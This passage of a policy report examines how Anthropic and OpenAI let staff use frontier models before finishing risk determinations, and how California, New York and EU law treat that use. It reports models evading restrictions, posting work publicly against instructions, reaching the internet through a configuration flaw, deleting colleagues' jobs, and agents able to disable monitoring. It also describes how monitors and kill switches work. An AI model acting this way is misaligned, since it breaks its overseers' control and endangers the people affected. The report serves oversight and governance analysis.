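| Sabotage by a misaligned model | The risk applies to this model; "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Alignment tests, training data and monitored use by staff |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model | Mostly staff's experience of using the model |

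Anthropic generally bases its final determinations on the versions it might release, together with trends during training. The released version of Mythos Preview included changes Anthropic made because of what happened in internal use. That version therefore didn't exist on 24 February, and Anthropic almost certainly hadn't made its final determinations by then. Anthropic may have had provisional views, particularly on weapons, for which it tested an earlier checkpoint. But staff probably had access for several weeks before the final determinations.

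Anthropic's method for assessing automated research made the delay unavoidable. Mythos Preview beat the top human performance level on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, as the models just before it had done. Passing these tasks was therefore no longer a sign of danger, and Anthropic could no longer use them to show that a model was below the threshold.

The main reason Anthropic gives for its conclusion is that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer based this judgment on talking to employees and watching how research was going. Of 18 people Anthropic surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected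 these numbers would fall if it questioned people further, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

Some of the evidence suggested that AI might have doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, which is the speedup in its threshold. On Anthropic's own index, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributes this to advances by human researchers, but it can't publish the details. Staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimates that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain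 about ten times as large.

Early impressions were unreliable too. In the first weeks, some staff claimed that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it. A determination in the first week could therefore have overstated the risk, so Anthropic had a good reason to take its time.

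Staff therefore had to use the model for research before Anthropic could decide whether it was too good at research. This awkward order is a real case of the earlier objection to thresholds of this kind, which had looked rather theoretical. Yet it isn't obvious that the whole company had to take part. The survey covered only 18 people, so a few dozen researchers, working under closer supervision for a month, could have provided it, along with the failed tasks and most of what the officer needed to see. They would have generated far fewer sessions, though, and might never have encountered the rarest incidents.

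### Should the February risk report have covered the model?

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) on the day staff access began and version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk post, noticed the timing and asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview. The report evidently didn't cover it, since Anthropic later described Claude Opus 4.6 as the most capable model discussed there.

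The omission matters because, as GovAI note, Anthropic uses these reports to explain its decisions to continue developing and deploying models. The February report gave Anthropic's justification for using Opus 4.6, but on the day it appeared, staff were moving on to a much stronger model.

Under version 3.0's conditions for internal models, Anthropic had to include Mythos Preview only if the model was found to be one that could pose significant extra risks, or if it was used for large-scale autonomous research. Whether either condition was met depends on several facts.

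- Was the model deployed when the report came out? Both happened on 24 February, and Anthropic gives the date without the hour. If the report came first, the model was still in testing.
- Had Anthropic made the determination? It had been worried enough to hold its first review of this kind, and "could pose" is a low bar. But a worry that leads to a test isn't a determination, and the test had just come out well.
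- Was it using the model for autonomous research on a large scale? It can hardly have done so on the first day. Later it used the model extensively as an autonomous agent, sometimes with little human involvement.

Going by the wording, Anthropic probably didn't have to include the model, and it couldn't have written a serious analysis overnight. But it could have added a sentence saying that staff were about to start using a much more capable model and that an analysis would follow.

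Anthropic's description of its earlier practice counts against the more suspicious reading of the coincidence, that it changed its policy so that it could open Mythos Preview to staff. Version 2.2, which applied until then, arguably made staff wait for a determination. But if Anthropic used to release checkpoints to staff based on tests during training, it had never read version 2.2 so strictly and didn't need a new policy to give them Mythos Preview. A commenter on the forum also pointed out that a company that wanted to keep the model out of the report could have opened access a day later and avoided the question.

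*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a longer post on the same forum, focuses on the weeks after 24 February and the policy's 30-day rule. Under that rule, Anthropic has 30 days to publish a discussion of a model's risks after determining that the model poses significant additional risks. If it made that determination on the day staff got access, the discussion was due on about 26 March and came out 12 days late, on 7 April. If it made the determination on 8 March or later, the discussion was on time. If it never made one, no deadline applied.

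The post describes this part of the case as unclear, mostly because nobody outside Anthropic knows what "significant" means here. Anthropic did conclude that the risk of sabotage was higher than for its earlier models. But a very low risk can double and still be very low, so one can argue either way about whether the increase was significant. According to the post, neither of the April documents states plainly whether Mythos Preview met the condition.

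The author thinks a different breach is more likely. When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must publish the discussion without any 30-day allowance, and some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. Anthropic cited this rule on releases when it explained its April analysis, although members of the public still couldn't get the model on 7 April, so it arguably hadn't been publicly deployed. If the limited release in April triggered the rule, it is hard to see why the partners' earlier access didn't.

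All of this would matter less if the policy required the determination before staff got access, as the post also recommends. Anthropic would then have had to commit to an answer on 24 February. That answer might have been wrong, given how much Anthropic later learned about the model, but everyone could have seen when it decided and on what evidence. The order of events on that day is unknown, and so is whether Anthropic ever made a determination about Claude Mythos Preview as an internal model.

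### What Anthropic has reported about later models

In the April system card, Anthropic promised to repeat the review for future models. Three months later, version 3.4 of its policy still didn't require such a review before staff could use a model.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of a single new model, Anthropic (2026) again rated the alignment risk "very low". It first wrote "low" in the summary, then corrected this in June to match the body. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the best scores so far on its automated audit. These are judgments about the models' behavior, so outsiders can't tell from them whether a review came before staff use or how long it lasted.

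Anthropic again learned from internal use with Claude Mythos 5.1, when its monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety measures. Another 24-hour review might not have prevented them. If the behavior was about as rare as in Mythos Preview, a day of testing would more likely than not have missed it.

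## How has OpenAI handled staff use of models still under assessment?

During 2026 OpenAI let staff use new models while it was still assessing them, but it attached more conditions as the year went on. It withdrew one research model from staff after it misbehaved. For its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, it tightened the safeguards 25 days before it formally decided how dangerous the model was. In November it described a safety review that a frontier model must pass before employees can use it for ordinary work.

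### The long-running research model

OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored use of a research model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that the model kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, and that it once posted its work publicly despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests hadn't captured this behavior, and the company suspended access.

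Before restoring staff access to the model, OpenAI created new tests based on the failures. It also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions over long sessions, and it trained this model to retain them better. It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

The biggest change was to monitoring. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can produce a result nobody would have approved. The new monitor follows the whole session and can pause the work and alert the user. The user can let the model continue if the alarm looks false, which is convenient but leaves the decision with the person who most wants the task finished.

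OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity, but it gives no figures. It acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same bad action in a replay. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards around failures like these, so the replays are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would catch failures that nobody has seen yet. Several weeks after it began restoring limited access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention.

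### Was limited staff use a necessary test?

The episode somewhat supports OpenAI's argument for combining tests with limited, monitored use. The existing tests missed the problem, and OpenAI found it while the model had few enough users that the company could simply withdraw it.

Making staff wait for a capability determination might not have helped either, because in these failures the model did not keep to its instructions. OpenAI could have finished every test it had at the time and still given staff the same model.

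But OpenAI's examples don't show that staff needed the model for their work. The public post happened during an internal evaluation. The other failure that OpenAI describes at length also happened while the model was trying to solve an assigned problem, which testers could presumably have given it without anyone else having access. Both are good reasons to run longer tests in a stronger sandbox.

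OpenAI also knew from the start that it had built a model for long tasks and that its tests suited shorter ones. It could have monitored whole sessions from the first day instead of waiting until an incident made the need clear. In that respect, it gave staff access too early, even if some limited use would have been worthwhile anyway.

OpenAI withdrew the model and quickly took down the public post, but other people had already seen the method in it and used it in their own work. Little harm came of this because the method was a faster way to train a small language model. If the post had contained a confidential file, that file would have been just as hard to get back.

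The AI commentator thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing use of the model and describing the problems in detail, but objects that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. This objection has some merit. OpenAI did try to improve the model's behavior, but in the replays the model still sometimes tried to reach systems it had no good reason to touch. OpenAI restored staff access because it judged that the safeguards would catch the serious cases.

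### Astra's 25 days before the designation

Astra is the clearest example so far of safeguards that came before a capability determination. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

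- It can find unknown security flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI based the announcement on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It described the finding as preliminary and had not yet classified Astra as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

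The announcement affected every computing job that ran Astra, such as training runs, tests and agents' sessions.

| | Before 7 August | From 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Concentrated on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs | All use of Astra with tools |
| Security | OpenAI was introducing stricter controls for its more capable models | The strictest level for every Astra workload |
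| Work that fell short | After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was clearing research workloads to resume one at a time | On hold until it met the new standard |

OpenAI described the new monitoring on 18 August. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the session as a whole. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detection. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A harmful session could therefore run for about an hour after detection before anyone had to stop it.

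OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a team running agents on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more. OpenAI committed to this before it had to, which a company monitoring only for show probably would not have done.

The security rules delayed a lot of work. On 18 August, 11 days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because a company needs safety tests to decide when paused work can resume.

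By 1 September the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. When experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

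### Why Astra's safeguards didn't have to wait

If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, staff and agents would have used Astra under the older rules for another 25 days. On 7 August, the company didn't know that the model was Critical, but it knew that being wrong would have serious consequences.

Read strictly, the Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models requires at least a forecast that a model will reach the threshold, which is a higher bar than being unable to rule it out. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slowdown in Astra's development as required by the framework. OpenAI seems to have read its own rule cautiously, although a less cautious company could have followed the wording and carried on until September.

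Astra is also a better example than Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5.3-Codex because its restrictions began during development and applied to the company's own work. The other two models' developers announced precautionary designations at launch, after staff had presumably been using the models for some time.

However, OpenAI didn't make everyone wait for the determination. It paused only the activities that fell short of the new standard. On 28 August, four days before the designation, it also restarted the large reinforcement learning run that it had been holding back for future versions of Astra. The restart depended on new safety and security requirements being in place, not on the formal decision. This is a reasonable way to run a precautionary system, because the safeguards are already designed for the worse outcome, but it relies entirely on those safeguards working.

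OpenAI offered some evidence that Astra would behave well. In a simulated test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a limited number of tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model passed 100 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%.

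### What was in place before 7 August?

OpenAI doesn't say when staff first used Astra or how many had access. It was already running internal activities with the model by 7 August, since it paused some of them, so the interim period was longer than 25 days.

Astra had some protection before then. OpenAI's monitoring already concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models, so ordinary staff use was probably among the more closely monitored uses. The company had also begun to introduce stricter security measures during Astra's development. After the Hugging Face attack, it had barred frontier-model jobs from its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed them back under tighter controls. Some training for Astra also stopped during the two-week pause.

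OpenAI's weak point was research work it considered less risky. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the model behind the Hugging Face attack had run without monitoring because the company underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later.

When a company matches safeguards to what it believes a model can do, an underestimate leaves the model with too little protection and makes the company less likely to notice its mistake. With Astra, OpenAI stopped distinguishing between riskier and safer uses and monitored everything that involved tools. It could have applied the same rule to the first usable checkpoint, because it didn't need a cyber evaluation to know that the model would have tools.

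The Hugging Face attack would probably have led to many of the August changes even without the precautionary finding. But the extra monitoring was a direct result of that finding. OpenAI says it added this requirement once it had determined that Astra might be Critical.

### Three stages, with a review before each advance

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out how it handles models from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of the process in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model moves from research to internal deployment to external deployment, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move.

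| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence or conditions | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | An approved safety justification for each task in which the model acts as an agent | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model; misuse classifiers in place | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
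| External deployment | Work for a wide range of people and organisations | More alignment and safety tests; a look back at alerts from staff use; outside testing for the most capable models | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

Staff use research-stage models inside the isolated environment. OpenAI keeps its strictest controls there because a model may not have finished its safety training, and because OpenAI can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Research can also involve very large numbers of agents, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and nobody individually reviews most of their actions.

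The move to internal deployment matters most for staff use. Employees might, for instance, get the model in their own version of ChatGPT and try it on real work. OpenAI calls this move a major change in risk. A model that before could damage only an isolated environment can now affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products.

Before this move, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of earlier work in its coding tool Codex to see how the new model behaves. Anthropic did much the same in its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. However, old records contain only the kinds of work that staff gave to older models. If a new model can work alone for three days and the longest record covers three hours, the replay can't show how the model behaves on day two. OpenAI had roughly this problem with the long-running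 model.

OpenAI also applies its cyberattack and biological weapons classifiers to staff, in the same configuration the public gets. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework does for High biological capability. By default, employees who use Codex must run it with a system that checks potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

OpenAI now requires tests before internal deployment, which is an advance on a framework that clearly covered only some internal agents. But the tests listed for this stage mainly check whether the model behaves well and whether monitors can follow it. The account doesn't mention a finished capability determination as a condition, so a model could apparently pass the review and go to staff while still under assessment for biological or cyber capability.

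There is a decent argument for letting staff use the model before its assessment is complete, as there was with Mythos Preview, and the classifiers provide some protection while the biology tests continue. But at least a quick test of cyber capability ought to come first, because it affects whether the sandboxes and monitors will work.

### How quickly can OpenAI stop a model?

On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that teams should pause the activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, the teams missed that target by a wide margin.

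OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room must approve each request to the model, so a stop works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. If Control Room fails, frontier research models also stop.

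In September, most of the delay came before anyone stopped the work, and a faster switch alone doesn't fix that. But the monitor can also trigger Control Room to stop the work, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in the Russian-language outlet The Insider. That could remove most of the delay if OpenAI accepts the resulting false alarms.

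Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. For staff use outside that infrastructure, where a model can read Slack messages and source code, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. It watches especially for signs that a model is sending confidential data somewhere it shouldn't.

### What the safety-case guidelines add

OpenAI's rules about evidence draw on its September guidelines, which cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous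 for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the context in which the system is deployed. An argument that a model is safe to train might rely on the model having no internet access. Once staff can use it with the internet and Slack, that argument no longer applies, and OpenAI needs a new one based on the model's behavior and the monitoring.

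The September guidelines were about training runs, so on their own they would let OpenAI document a run properly and then give staff a checkpoint from it without making a further case for doing so. The November reviews partly fill this gap by requiring evidence before internal deployment. The Insider also reports that any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification before it can run under Control Room. This requirement is closer to an enforced rule than a guideline, though a justification for one task may be much less thorough than a safety case.

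OpenAI's staff have to be willing to write these arguments honestly, even when the conclusion is inconvenient. In October, three dismissed safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure of the rules. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but a review is worth little if staff think an unfavorable finding could get them fired.

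### Who decides, and does the process bind OpenAI?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. "May" leaves open whether the group reviews every move to internal deployment or only the difficult ones. 日本時事新聞 doesn't name anyone who has to approve the move. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under the Preparedness Framework, and presumably does so for internal deployment too.

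Leadership also has commercial reasons to want staff to have the best model soon. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The August delays are evidence against this allegation. Outsiders do not yet check OpenAI's decisions about staff use. The company has given independent assessors access to some models and safety-case documents, but according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the agreed assessments tests whether it follows its own safety practices.

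The November process binds OpenAI less firmly than a clause in its framework would. Both are voluntary promises, but the framework is a versioned policy that sets out what OpenAI will do with future models, so changing it means changing a commitment. The November document describes how OpenAI manages risk now. If OpenAI skipped a review, critics could fairly say that it hadn't done what it described, but if it later dropped the reviews openly, it would be harder to argue that it had broken a promise.

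OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and in September that it was working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices. Its present description of those practices does not specify who has to act or when. A clause such as "no frontier model enters internal deployment until the Safety Advisory Group has approved a written safety case" would specify both.

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed shared rules for the industry. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal does not specify how to enforce these rules.

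The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is useful in the interim period because a company can calculate it immediately, without giving the model to staff. But Pachocki acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Effective compute has a similar weakness.

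It is too early to say how the November reviews work in practice. As of early November, OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page listed no system card for GPT-6.2, and its newest card, for GPT-6.1 Terra, was dated 26 October. The first card for a model reviewed under the new process should state when the model moved to internal deployment, what results were available that day, and which body approved the move. With those facts and the date of the capability determination, outsiders could work out for the first time how long OpenAI's staff had used a model before the company decided how dangerous it was.

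## What does the law require before a model is used internally?

OpenAI's November reviews are voluntary, like nearly everything else that delays staff use of a new model. No law in force in California or the European Union clearly requires a developer to finish assessing a model's risks before its employees start using it. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't seem to either. California comes closest, by requiring large developers to publish how they review risks when they decide to use a model extensively inside the company. The state can fine them for not doing what they published.

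Even that is recent. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". California's governor signed the state's law five months later.

### How California's law treats staff use

California's *SB 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

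The Act's clearest deadline requires a large developer to publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results, before or at the same time as it deploys a new model. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Employees presumably aren't third parties, so a large developer could let its whole staff use a new model for months without having to publish the report.

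Unlike internal use, giving a model to outside partners counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Some partners had Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published its system card. Anthropic didn't yet have to publish a report if these partners were mainly testing the model, but it arguably did if they were mainly using it to find flaws in their own software.

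Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics, and then comply with it. Three of these topics matter most for staff use:

- reviewing assessments and safeguards as part of "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally"
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight
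- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering

The Act's requirement to review assessments comes closest to a rule about what must happen before staff use a model, because it refers to the decision to use one, but it covers only extensive use. The requirement to manage risk covers any internal use, even by five people, but doesn't specify when the assessment must happen.

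The Act also does not require the assessments under review to be complete. In the earlier invented calendar, suppose a manager read checkpoint A's benchmark scores on the morning the engineers got access and judged the existing monitoring adequate. That manager would have reviewed the assessments and the safeguards, even if the full assessment was finished later.

### What counts as extensive use?

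The Act doesn't define "extensively", and the obvious measures, headcount and computing power, give different results. Three hundred engineers asking a model for code looks extensive by headcount. One researcher running 10,000 agents doesn't, although the agents use far more computing power and could do more damage. Using a single agent that can merge code into the next model's training pipeline isn't extensive by either measure, but it may be the riskiest of the three.

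The timing of the decision is also unclear. If 20 people use a model in its first week, 60 in its second and 300 by its fourth, the company may never hold a meeting about extensive use. The Legislature instructed courts to interpret the Act liberally to serve its purposes, which favors treating gradual growth as a decision. A developer can avoid much of this argument by defining extensive use in its framework, for example as "more than 50 users, or any agent that can change production code", though it could also choose a very lenient definition.

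The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Deleting colleagues' computing jobs, as Mythos Preview did, is not a catastrophe under this definition, though the same tendency in a stronger model might cause one.

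### The summaries California receives

Every three months, a large developer has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office may show them only to staff who specifically need them.

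The company must summarise "any assessment" it has made, but the obligation to make one comes mostly from what it has promised in its framework. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, read this as a duty to produce internal-use risk reports, which is a little stronger than the wording. In practice, though, a large developer would find it hard to explain having nothing to send.

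The summaries can easily arrive after the interim period has ended. Suppose Anthropic had sent one on 23 February 2026, the day before staff got Mythos Preview. On a three-month schedule, the next would have been due on 23 May, more than six weeks after Anthropic published its own analysis. The Act also gives the office no power to approve or stop internal use, so an earlier summary would have informed the state but would not have required Anthropic to delay that use.

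### Does the Act set a standard?

The law mostly requires developers to follow the risk plans they write themselves. Delaney and colleagues note that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for these plans. California requires a plan to describe the developer's review before wide internal use of a model. A plan would probably meet that requirement whether it said that managers look at the available test results first or barred staff from using the model until the developer had determined its capabilities.

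California's legislature passed a stricter rule in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, SB 1047, came from the same senator and would have required developers to assess whether a large model could cause critical harm before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. That would have covered an engineer asking a new checkpoint for code. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, calls the new approach "very light-touch".

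Under SB 53, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The law also bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Under this arrangement, a company that lets staff use a model before its determination breaks the law only if it had promised to wait, so making the promise adds legal risk. The company can also withdraw the promise by changing its framework. The Act gives it 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so the change could apparently take effect before anyone outside the company had read about it.

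There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Assessment methods change quickly, and a test written into law in 2025 might be useless by 2027. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare developers and complain when one falls short. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex contrary to its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

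That complaint was about a public release, which anyone could see. Outsiders rarely learn when staff first got a model, so enforcing a promise about internal use depends much more on employees. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation to the attorney general, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who reported that the company had skipped a promised review would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

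### Does the suit against OpenAI rely on these duties?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and the way the company develops and tests models. The suit doesn't appear to rely on SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* names two grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither that account nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions SB 53.

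A breach of SB 53 could still, in principle, support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the alleged practices as "unfair" or "fraudulent", and neither ground requires a breach of SB 53.

The choice makes sense because Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, while SB 53 offers only the civil penalty. For any company large enough to face that penalty, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A nuisance claim also avoids the main weakness of SB 53, because it concerns the danger to the public regardless of what the company promised.

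Most of the conduct at issue in Bonta's suit against OpenAI is testing, not practical use by staff. But according to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If he wins an order that covers such agents, it could restrict internal use more directly than anything in SB 53. Any such order is some way off. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

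SB 53's rules on reporting incidents also fit the Hugging Face attack poorly. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but only outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behavior. The attack began in an evaluation of hacking skills, and lawyers could dispute whether that evaluation was designed to provoke deception.

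OpenAI also disclosed the attack to the European AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the legal research organisation LawAI, contrasts this with recent assessments suggesting that US state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting and "greater visibility into internal deployments". That visibility would make incident reports more useful, because a regulator who knows nothing about how a company uses a model will struggle to tell whether an incident is minor.

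### The EU's rules and the dispute over internal use

The EU AI Act regulates companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, which means making them available there for the first time. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The duty to notify the European Commission can clearly begin before release, because a developer has two weeks to do so once it knows that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The developer need not have assessed the model by then.

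Lawyers can argue either way about whether the Act requires a risk assessment for a model that only staff are using. Delaney and colleagues point out that the Act requires assessment of the risks from a model's development and use but never specifies whether internal use is in scope.

On a narrow reading, a model used only internally has not been placed on the market, so the duties haven't started. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, supports this reading. It excludes a company's own model from those duties when the model is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

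On the broader reading, a frontier developer's internal use is rarely that isolated. If engineers use a new model to write the code for a chatbot that millions of Europeans use, the model's work may well be essential to a service for others. The reference to risks from development would also achieve little if a developer could ignore those risks until development was over.

The narrow reading seems to fit the definitions better, at least before a first release. For a model that the developer will soon release in Europe, the dispute is mainly about timing, because the developer will have to assess the model anyway. The dispute matters more for a model that the developer keeps for its own research, since the duties might never apply under the narrow reading.

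The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act, and it binds only those that sign it. Its safety and security chapter is clearer than the Act about internal use. Delaney and colleagues report that the chapter defines "use" to include use by the developer itself. Signatories must consider whether a model could automate AI research, and must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by the model.

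The chapter also calls for assessment throughout a model's life. The full assessment has to come before the model goes on the market, and signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they set themselves. These can depend on elapsed time, training computation, stage of development or who has access. A signatory could therefore make first staff access a trigger and run quick tests then, which would be sensible, but it could also choose triggers unrelated to staff.

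Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe how the developer has used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This gives the AI Office information that a public system card might leave out. If staff have used the model to write training code for its successor, the AI Office should learn about it, though perhaps only after that code is in use.

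### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has substantially the same text as California's law, according to Delaney and colleagues. This includes the clauses on reviewing a model before extensive internal use, managing the risks of internal use, and reporting on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

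New York's law therefore seems to have the same gaps as California's. If "deploy" also means giving a model to a third party in New York, developers don't have to publish assessments until release, and staff can already have the model by then. New York does add a second authority that might respond when a developer breaks its own framework.

A reader of Illinois' SB 315 or another state's bill can first check whether "deploy" includes use by employees, whether any duty begins when staff first get access to a model, and whether the bill specifies how thorough the assessment must be.

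### What better reporting would add

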